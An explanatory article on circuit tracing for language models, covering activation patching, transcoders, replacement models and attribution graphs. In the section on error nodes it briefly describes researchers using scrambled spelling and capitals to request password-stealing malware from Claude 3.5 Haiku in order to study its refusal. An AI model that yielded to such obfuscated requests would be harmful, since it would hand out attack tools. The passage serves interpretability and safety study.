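# Circuit tracing for language models: what full circuit logs capture and how cheaper methods approximate them

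## What circuit tracing records inside a language model

Circuit tracing is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a language model contributed to a particular output and how those parts affected one another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of neural networks. The result is usually a graph whose nodes are parts of the model active on one prompt and whose edges measure how much one part influenced another. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) hope that such graphs will expose reasoning steps that never appear in a model's written output. Detailed graphs take a lot of compute, so researchers have developed a range of substitutes that need less.

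### One prompt through a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent model continues with "Rome". To do so, it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. For simplicity, suppose each of the four words is one token. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token, and from then on every position in the prompt has its own running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

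Each layer has two stages. In the attention stage, several attention heads work in parallel, and each moves information from some positions to others. In the MLP stage (for multilayer perceptron), the model processes every position separately. Neither stage overwrites the stream; each adds its output to what is already there. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the stream after layer $i$ is

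$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is the attention output, $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ is the MLP output and $\mathbf{r}^{(0)}$ is the embedding. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model on which much of this research began, repeats the step 12 times. GPT-3 repeats it 96 times.

An MLP layer consists of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector of its own by that activation and adds the product to the stream.

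After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position ("in") by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives every vocabulary entry a score, called a logit, and another function converts the logits into probabilities. The word "in" gives no clue to Rome, so attention heads, the only components that can move information between positions, must have carried information about the Colosseum from the second position to the fourth. The final vector is a sum of everything the layers added, so the logit for "Rome" is a sum too. Much of circuit tracing relies on splitting the logit into these contributions, because every head and neuron adds or subtracts a definite amount, apart from the effect of a normalization step that rescales the stream just before the unembedding.

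### Attention: where from, and what

An attention head does two separable jobs. For a destination position $i$, its output is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \mathbf{x}_j$$

where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the stream at position $j$ as the head receives it. The weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one, make up the attention pattern: they fix how much the head draws from each position. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from the destination with a "key" vector from each possible source, and researchers call this half of the head the QK circuit. The product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head extracts from a source and adds at the destination. That half is the OV circuit. In the Colosseum prompt, a QK circuit might direct a head at "in" towards "Colosseum", while the OV circuit of the same head would settle which facts about the Colosseum arrive.

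Elhage and colleagues found a small flaw in simple models that shows the division between the QK and OV circuits. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit can only direct attention from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and the OV circuit can only promote "mind" and "bay" once the head attends to "keep", so neither circuit combines all three words.

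The same division lets a researcher run the model once, save the attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the logits then become a linear function of the tokens, so the researcher can split the logits exactly into parts. The analysis shows what moved between positions but not why the model moved it, because it doesn't explain the attention patterns themselves.

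### Neurons and features

Neurons seem like the natural units for a trace. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align meaningful properties with single neurons. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no such special meaning, because rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

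Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they activate for several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more properties than there are dimensions to hold them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in tiny networks that had to store five artificial properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions that are not at right angles interfere, so one active property looks like faint activity in others, but the interference does little harm when the properties seldom occur together. Large models have far more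 room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

If the meaningful directions are spread across neurons in this way, each neuron will take part in many of them. It is less certain how far the toy result carries over to real models, as *Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove superposition. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways that neurons can become polysemantic. In the simplest, the properties lie at right angles to one another but not along the neurons.

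Researchers want to replace the neuron with the *feature*, a term that has never had a settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three candidates: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It leans towards the third, which it describes as slightly circular. In circuit tracing, the term has a more practical meaning: a unit, learned by an auxiliary network and active on few inputs, that researchers intend to represent one recognisable concept or function. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) describe a feature in GPT-2 small that is easier to label than many. The tokens that most directly activated it were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames and most of them Polish.

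### Circuits

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's internal units and their connections that carries out some behaviour. In a well-known early example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It attributed most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. One group detects that "John" has occurred twice, the S-inhibition heads steer later heads away from the repeated name, and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The S-inhibition heads act through the QK side, by changing the name movers' queries and therefore where they attend. A trace that held attention patterns fixed would show "Mary" being copied to the output but miss the step that ruled out "John".

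Researchers use three kinds of measurement to study circuits. The one that needs the least computation is a record of *activations*, which lists which units were active and how strongly. It takes a single run of the model, but it does not show whether an active unit affected the answer, and many do not.

A record of *contributions* adds a calculation. If a neuron has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit for "Rome", the neuron contributes 1. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the edges of their attribution graphs, which map such contributions for a single prompt, in just this way:

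$$A_{s \rightarrow t} = a_s\, w_{s \rightarrow t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \rightarrow t}$ is the weight of its direct connection to the target. The number is calculated without changing anything in the model. It measures the source's direct contribution to the target's sum in one run, and excludes any effect the source may also have through other routes.

The remaining kind records the effect of an *intervention*: a researcher alters a unit and observes what happens to the output.

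### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation, the bluntest intervention, removes whatever information an activation carried. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of texts. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation because zero is arbitrary and later parts of a model may rely on the activation's usual value. Either way, the result can be hard to interpret. If ablating an MLP layer makes the model fail to complete "The Colosseum is in" correctly, the layer may have held the identity of the landmark, the fact that the sentence concerns a location, or merely the fact that it is in English.

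Activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run, narrows this down. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with the same prompt:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP layer, with the version from the Louvre run.
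3. Compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those of an ordinary Colosseum run.
4. Repeat for every other layer of interest.

If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the patched layer carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The test can't detect information that the prompts share, because patching leaves it unchanged. With "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source prompt, the same procedure would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt.

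The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Putting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run tests whether a component was necessary for the answer "Rome", and the reverse tests whether it was sufficient. The two tests can disagree when a circuit needs two components, because replacing either one in the Colosseum run breaks the circuit, but restoring only one in the Louvre run doesn't produce "Rome". *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, which would be a mistake in this case.

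Interventions can also give different results from calculated contributions. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name to the output only when the usual name movers are ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution. A head that contributed $X$ to a logit would then seem, under ablation, to contribute only $0.3X$. Both figures are correct, since the first measures what the head supplied in the normal run and the second measures how much the logit falls without it.

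Interventions give the most direct causal evidence of the three, but they scale badly because each component needs its own run. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) consider testing every active feature on a prompt, at one run per feature, computationally demanding even for small models.

### From hand-found circuits to saved graphs

Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, beginning with Elhage and colleagues' 2021 work on attention-only models of one or two layers and the Mary-and-John circuit in 2022. In 2023, a method called ACDC automated the search by patching, though still with coarse parts such as whole heads. Later work used finer units. In June 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits through transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate MLP layers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) built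 circuits out of features because heads and neurons were hard to interpret. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced attribution graphs and applied them to an 18-layer research model, with a companion paper on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Open tools for making these graphs came out that May with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the public website Neuronpedia could also generate graphs with interpretable attention units for one small model. Researchers also returned to neurons in 2026. Arora and colleagues argued that January that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as compact as those made of learned features, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse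 Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) took up the neuron approach in November.

Circuit tracing projects save different data and have no common format for it, and "circuit log" has no standard definition. The software library that Hanna and colleagues describe returns a matrix of direct effects among input tokens, features, error terms and output logits. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, stored one graph file per example with a line of metadata, but kept at most 8,192 feature nodes and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) comes with an 11-megabyte bundle for a single case, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The bundle can be used to redraw the published graph without running the model, but not to compute a new one.

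Here a *full trace*, or full circuit log, means the complete, unpruned attribution graph saved for one prompt, together with its activations, its error terms and the settings of the run. A *CodeCircuit* file that hit the cap would not qualify. A *cheap approximation*, or lightweight fallback, is any record that needs fewer resources and is used in place of a full trace, whether it comes from gradients, the model's own neurons or a direct readout of activations. "Full" means that the whole graph was saved, not that it captures all of the model's computation. Anthropic said in its announcement that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output. One reason they are partial is that the standard graph describes a version of the model in which a trained substitute replaces the MLP layers.

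## Replacing MLP layers with readable features

Researchers replace the MLP layers because contributions are hard to trace through them. An attention head with a fixed attention pattern only multiplies and adds, so doubling its input doubles its output. An MLP neuron doesn't work this way. Suppose a neuron turns negative sums into zero, and two earlier features add 3 and −4 to its sum. The neuron outputs zero with both features, 3 with only the first, and zero with only the second. Giving each feature a fixed share of the credit can't account for all three outputs.

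Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the standard tool for finding features, do not solve this problem. An SAE takes the activation vector at one point in the model, expresses it as a small number of active features from a large dictionary, and rebuilds the vector from them. This describes what the model represents at that point but leaves the neurons between one SAE and the next unchanged. SAE features also tend to be combinations of many neurons, so Dunefsky and colleagues warn that tracing one feature's effect on another across an MLP may involve too many neurons to be feasible. A gradient can approximate the effect, but the gradient changes from prompt to prompt.

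A transcoder has the same two parts as an SAE, with an encoder that computes feature activations and a decoder that turns them back into a vector. But it takes an MLP layer's input and predicts that layer's output, so its features approximate the layer's nonlinear computation. Each active feature adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, and each later feature takes a fixed weighted sum of the stream. If the dot product of the first feature's vector and the second feature's weights is 0.4, an activation of 5 in the first feature adds 2 to the second feature's sum, and an activation of 10 adds 4. Dunefsky and colleagues call the dot product the input-invariant part and the activation the input-dependent part. The second feature then applies its own nonlinear function to the sum. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the team found transcoders at least as good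 as SAEs in interpretability, sparsity and faithfulness to the original model.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. For a single token position, let $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ the output of the original MLP there. The encoder computes the activations of that layer's features:

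$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, \mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0 and an input of 0.6 stays 0.6. Subtracting the threshold and setting negative results to zero would instead turn 0.6 into 0.1. JumpReLU therefore separates whether a feature is active from how strongly it is active. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also attributes this advantage to TopK, an alternative that keeps only the $K$ largest activations.

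The decoders then reconstruct the MLP output:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

At layer 3, for example, the CLT adds up the contributions of features from layers 1, 2 and 3. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so its effect can differ between layers.

Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The first is the squared reconstruction error over all $L$ layers:

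$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

This term pulls each layer's reconstruction towards the real MLP output. A CLT can't satisfy it by getting only the model's final answer right. On its own, however, the term would let the CLT use as many features as it liked on every token, and the result would be unreadable. The second loss puts a price on active features:

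$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c \cdot \|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Each layer has $N$ features, and $\|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating feature $i$'s decoder vectors. The tanh function rises almost in proportion to small inputs and levels off at 1. If $c$ and the decoder length are both 1, an activation of 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the penalty, an activation of 3 adds 0.995, and an activation of 6 adds hardly more than that. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the clearly active features. If the penalty left out the decoder length, training could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity against accuracy, while $c$ controls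 how soon the curve levels off.

### Per-layer and cross-layer designs

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) keeps only the $\ell' = \ell$ term of the reconstruction sum, and researchers can train each layer's transcoder separately. A CLT with the same number of features is much larger. Anthropic's 18-layer research model has MLPs in 17 layers, so a CLT for it needs 153 decoder matrices (1 + 2 + … + 17), while a set of PLTs needs 17.

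A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders (PLTs). In many models, the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying old information so that new information doesn't drown it out. PLTs need a new feature for each round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven consisting entirely of PLT features for Copenhagen. The CLT collapsed this path into features at layer 1 that write directly to the later layers. Such shortcuts can misrepresent the original model, and this one hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another.

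Several groups have looked for a design that has the same benefit but needs less compute. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath et al., 2025), a joint post from five organisations, compared a range of architectures on GPT-2. CLTs generally did better than PLTs, though not dramatically, even with equal numbers of parameters. Skip transcoders add a matrix multiplication from a layer's input to its output, so the features don't have to model the linear part of the MLP. They reduced reconstruction error but did not produce better graphs, perhaps because the added path also carries forward errors from earlier layers. McDougall and colleagues had more success with skip connections on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. They found that fewer features accounted for a given share of the influence on the output, but they show this for only one prompt.

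The joint post also describes fine-tuning a set of skip PLTs directly on GPT-2's output distribution. This cut the divergence between GPT-2's predictions and those made with the PLTs from 0.33 to 0.20, but it did not make the graphs' explanation of the output more complete. The share of influence in the graphs that came from the prompt's tokens, rather than from reconstruction errors, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

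### How closely the features reproduce the model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes, starting at 300,000 features, on the 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their largest runs gave these results:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
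| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |

In the 18-layer model, 88 features were active per token, or about five of the nearly 600,000 in each layer. Haiku's CLT had three times as many features in total and more active at once, but almost twice the error.

Reconstruction error doesn't show whether the features could replace the MLPs in a running model. The researchers tested this with a *replacement model*, which uses the CLT's reconstruction in place of every MLP output and leaves attention unchanged. This is a hard test because errors compound. An error at one layer changes the residual stream that reaches the next, so the CLT must encode activations unlike those in its training data, which came only from the original model.

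With the largest 18-layer CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the test set. The researchers drew the test set from a varied public collection of text, but kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly and with less than 80 percent confidence. The confidence limit was meant to remove "boring" tokens, such as the end of a stock phrase, which even a crude stand-in might predict correctly. Agreement on ordinary text would therefore probably be higher than 50 percent. Since the original model was right about every token in the set, the replacement model was wrong wherever the two disagreed.

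The figure is similar for a model from outside Anthropic. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 59 percent token accuracy for a CLT on GPT-2 small, with 589,824 features and 79 active per token. GPT-2 small is easier to imitate, so the higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a better CLT.

### From replacement model to local replacement model

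A replacement model that often predicts a different word can't explain why the original chose the word it did. To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the replacement model so that it fits that prompt exactly:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Save the residual stream, the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, which are the numbers by which the model divides the stream to rescale it.
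2. Apply the CLT to the saved streams to find the active features and the reconstruction at each layer and position.
3. Subtract each reconstruction from the real MLP output. Add the difference, $\mathbf{e}^{\ell} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$, back in as a constant.
4. Fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their saved values.

The result is the *local replacement model*. Step 3 restores the exact MLP outputs. Step 4 removes the remaining nonlinear steps between features but leaves the attention patterns unexplained. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature, so each feature's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and errors.

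In an attribution graph, the errors appear as *error nodes*. An error node contributes to later nodes but receives no input, since it is a constant, and it can't be interpreted. Sometimes error nodes make up most of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. The CLT's training data probably contained little text like this. A CLT's errors are likely to be largest on unusual prompts, which are of special interest in safety research.

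### Why an exact match proves little

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model reproduces all of the original model's activations and logits. This would be true with any CLT, because step 3 adds back whatever the CLT missed. Even if the CLT always output zero, the match would be just as good, because the error nodes would contain the full MLP outputs.

Small reconstruction errors are better evidence that a transcoder matches the MLP's mechanism, but they don't prove it. Suppose two properties always occur together in the training text, and the MLP responds to one while a transcoder feature responds to the other. The transcoder would reconstruct the MLP's output perfectly, but its account of the mechanism would be wrong. Researchers could detect the mistake only by changing one property without the other. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor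 approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away. They use the term *mechanistic faithfulness* for how closely the replacement model's response to internal changes matches the original model's, and they have to test for it after training.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs, which are tables of how much each output would move if each input moved slightly. For a PLT at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between its Jacobian and that of the real MLP was about 0.3, where 1 means the same pattern of responses and 0 means unrelated patterns. By this measure, a transcoder can approximate an MLP's outputs while responding quite differently to small changes in its inputs.

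### What the features correspond to

Nearly all of that similarity came from what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder both line up with a single MLP neuron. On their own, these features matched the full transcoder's score of 0.3, while the other features scored about 0.05. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations.

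Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, and most features in one had no close match in the other. When the transcoders had 32,000 features, 9,800 had a match, and when they had a million, only 22,000 did. That is close to the number of neurons in the original layer (20,480, counting positive and negative activations separately). It is hard to argue that a feature belongs to the model if it disappears when the transcoder is retrained with different starting values.

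Transcoders do find some things that single neurons miss. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. The features responded most strongly to the right phrase 76 percent of the time, while the neurons almost never did. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these features.

Adding features to a CLT can also make them too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the CLT grew.

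The training loss does not reward a transcoder for preserving the geometry of the model's representations. There is evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. However, attribution graphs for addition show separate lookup features for different combinations of inputs, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" the underlying shape.

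### Open transcoders and training libraries

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic has not released its framework for training CLTs. Other groups have trained and published transcoders for open models. The circuit-tracer library, which computes graphs from trained transcoders, started with PLTs for two small models. By August 2025, it also supported CLTs (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). In December, Google DeepMind (2025) released a much larger set of transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family. Jakob Hansen has since pointed to BlueLight AI's open CLTs for Qwen3, which also work with circuit-tracer.

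| Open model | Transcoders available | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | PLT and CLT | Lindsey and colleagues; Lin |
| Qwen3 4B | PLT | Lin |
| Qwen3 family | CLT | Hansen |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PLT | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | PLT and CLT, with and without skip connections | McDougall and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | PLT, with and without skip connections | McDougall and colleagues |

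Even Google trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for models of up to a billion parameters. To save computation, McDougall and colleagues built each CLT from trained single-layer transcoders and then continued training. They selected features from the first layer to the last, skipping any that closely resembled one already selected from an earlier layer.

Researchers can use existing libraries to train their own transcoders. EleutherAI's clt-training suits groups with few GPUs because it computes the model's activations during training instead of storing them. CLT-Forge, released in March 2026, stores them in compressed form, which cut one training set from about 20 terabytes to 4. Draye and colleagues used it to train a CLT with just over a million features on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Their CLTs for this model and GPT-2 explained roughly 70 to 80 percent of the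 variance in MLP outputs. They believe theirs is the first open implementation to train a CLT on a model of that size, although other CLTs for the same model had been public since August 2025. Lin and colleagues reported in April 2026 that circuit-tracer could also load TopK PLTs trained at Meta.

All 13 transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested were for dense models, in which every token passes through the same MLP at each layer. Most leading open models now use a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many MLPs and has far more neurons in total. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below four, and say this in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

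## Computing an attribution graph

After fitting a local replacement model to a prompt, researchers can compute the prompt's attribution graph. They work backwards from the output and calculate how much each part of the model contributed directly to each later part.

### The four types of node

| Node | One for each | Sends edges | Receives edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | token in the prompt | yes | no |
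| Feature | feature active at a given position | yes | yes |
| Error | layer and position | yes | no |
| Output logit | likely next token | no | yes |

A feature that is active on two tokens has two nodes, and an inactive feature has none. Embeddings receive no edges because the model's computation starts with them, and error nodes receive none because they are constants. Every edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one, at the same or a later position, so the graph has no loops.

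Most tokens in the vocabulary have almost no chance of coming next, so they don't need nodes. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues creates logit nodes for the ten most likely tokens, or for fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95 percent of the probability. Users can also trace back from other quantities, such as the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John".

### From a source to a target

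A feature's *preactivation* is the weighted sum of the residual stream that the feature computes before applying its threshold. Because the stream is a running total, the preactivation splits into one part for each thing that earlier layers added. An edge is the part that comes from one source.

When source and target are at the same position, the source's decoder vector can reach the target through the residual stream alone, and the weight of that route is the dot product of the decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. If the source is at "Colosseum" and the target is at "in", an attention head has to move the vector between positions. A head with a fixed attention pattern multiplies the vector by the matrix $W_O W_V$ and by the attention weight. If the attention weight is 0.6 and the decoder vector, once multiplied by the matrix, has a dot product of 0.5 with the target's encoder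 vector, the weight of this route is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A source with an activation of 4 then adds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to the target's preactivation through this route.

The weight of an edge is the sum over all routes from source to target, and there are usually many. At each attention stage between the two, the vector can skip the heads or pass through any one of them. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, which gives 13 options per stage. Even for two features on the first token, where there are no earlier positions to attend to, ten attention stages give $13^{10}$ routes, or about 138 billion.

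For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the sum must also cover every layer to which the source writes before the target reads. Let the source $s$ be at layer $\ell_s$ and the target $t$ at layer $\ell_t$. With a slight change of notation, the formula of Ameisen and colleagues is

$$A_{s \rightarrow t} = a_s\, w_{s \rightarrow t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \left(\mathbf{f}^{enc}_t\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; \mathbf{f}^{dec}_{s,\ell}$$

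where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\mathbf{f}^{dec}_{s,\ell}$ is the decoder vector that it writes at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{f}^{enc}_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_\ell$ combines all the routes from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$. With a per-layer transcoder (PLT), only the term for $\ell = \ell_s$ remains.

The matrix also includes division by the saved normalization denominators. Some models subtract the mean from the stream before dividing. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applies circuit tracing to image generators, keeps this subtraction because it is already linear.

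An edge is direct in the sense that no other feature lies on any of its routes, though it can cross many layers and pass through several heads. Researchers still use this definition with little change. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), a study of simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, computed its edges with the same kind of formula.

### One backward pass per target

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients during training, adds up the 138 billion routes between each pair of features, which are too many to list. It starts from one number and works back through the model to find how sensitive that number is to each earlier value. In most of a neural network, a gradient describes only small changes, but the system here is linear, so the gradient holds for changes of any size and gives the edge weights exactly.

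To make the system linear, researchers apply stop-gradients to the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the MLP outputs, so that the backward pass treats these values as constants. The stop-gradients on MLP outputs also keep the edges direct, because without them the gradient would continue through the MLPs between source and target.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of whether Qwen3 models plan words in advance, describe the calculation for PLTs:

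1. Choose a target node and take its input vector. For a feature, this is the encoder vector. For a logit, it is the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector.
2. Insert this vector as a gradient at the point where the target reads the stream.
3. Run backpropagation, which produces a gradient vector for every earlier layer and position.
4. For each source, take the dot product of its output vector and the gradient at the point where it writes. The output vector is the embedding, the error vector, or a feature's decoder vector multiplied by its activation.
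5. Repeat for the next target.

Because step 1 subtracts the average logit, a logit node measures how far a token's logit is above the vocabulary average. A contribution that raised all logits equally would leave the probabilities unchanged, so it shouldn't count as a reason for any particular token.

One pass gives every edge into one target. A complete graph therefore needs one pass per feature or logit node, although researchers often skip the features with the least influence on the output. Mazur and colleagues avoid running the transcoders during these passes by using the saved MLP outputs in their place, along with the saved activations and the decoder vectors. *ADAG* (2026) computes edges between a model's own neurons in much the same way, with a similar linearization called relevance patching (RelP).

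### Why incoming edges add up

Since each edge is one source's part of the preactivation, a target's incoming edges add up to the whole. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write the rule as

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \rightarrow t}$$

where $h_t$ is the target's preactivation and the sum covers all of its sources. (The version in *Circuit Tracing* has $w_{s \rightarrow t}$ in place of $A_{s \rightarrow t}$, which must be a misprint, since the weights alone leave out the activations.)

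Strictly, the edges into a target add up to its preactivation minus a constant. Transcoders and some attention layers have biases, fixed numbers that they add whatever the input, and these have no nodes in the graph. Mazur and colleagues collect them into a single number for each target. They kept the transcoders' decoder biases out of the error nodes so that those nodes would contain only what the transcoder had failed to reproduce. If researchers simplify a graph by deleting small edges, the gap between the remaining sum and the preactivation measures how much they have lost.

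Edges can be negative, so a single edge can be larger than the target feature's total activation. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets, using text such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". At the "3", an opening-bracket feature contributed 314 percent of the activation, while a feature for the closing bracket just before it reduced the total. On average, 84 percent of the opening-bracket feature's contributions came through a single attention head.

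### A small graph worked through

Suppose a graph has one embedding, one error node, two features called A and B, and one logit. Ignore biases, and let A receive all its input from the embedding. A has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.5 to B. The error node adds 0.3 to B, and the embedding adds 0.2. If B's threshold is below 1.5, the edges are as follows:

| Source | Target | Calculation | Edge |
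|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | A | all of A's input | 2.0 |
| A | B | 2.0 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Error | B | given | 0.3 |
| Embedding | B | given | 0.2 |
| B | Logit | 1.5 × 2.0 | 3.0 |
| A | Logit | 2.0 × 0.5 | 1.0 |

B's preactivation is 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. This is above the threshold, so B's activation is also 1.5. The weights to the logit are 2.0 from B and 0.5 from A, so the edges into the logit are 3.0 from B and 1.0 from A, and the logit is 4.0.

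This graph takes three backward passes, one each from the logit, B and A. The pass from the logit gives a gradient of 2.0 at B and 0.5 at A. Without the stop-gradient on B, the gradient at A would be 0.5 + (0.5 × 2.0) = 1.5, and the edge from A to the logit would be 3.0, which combines A's direct contribution of 1.0 with the 2.0 it contributes through B.

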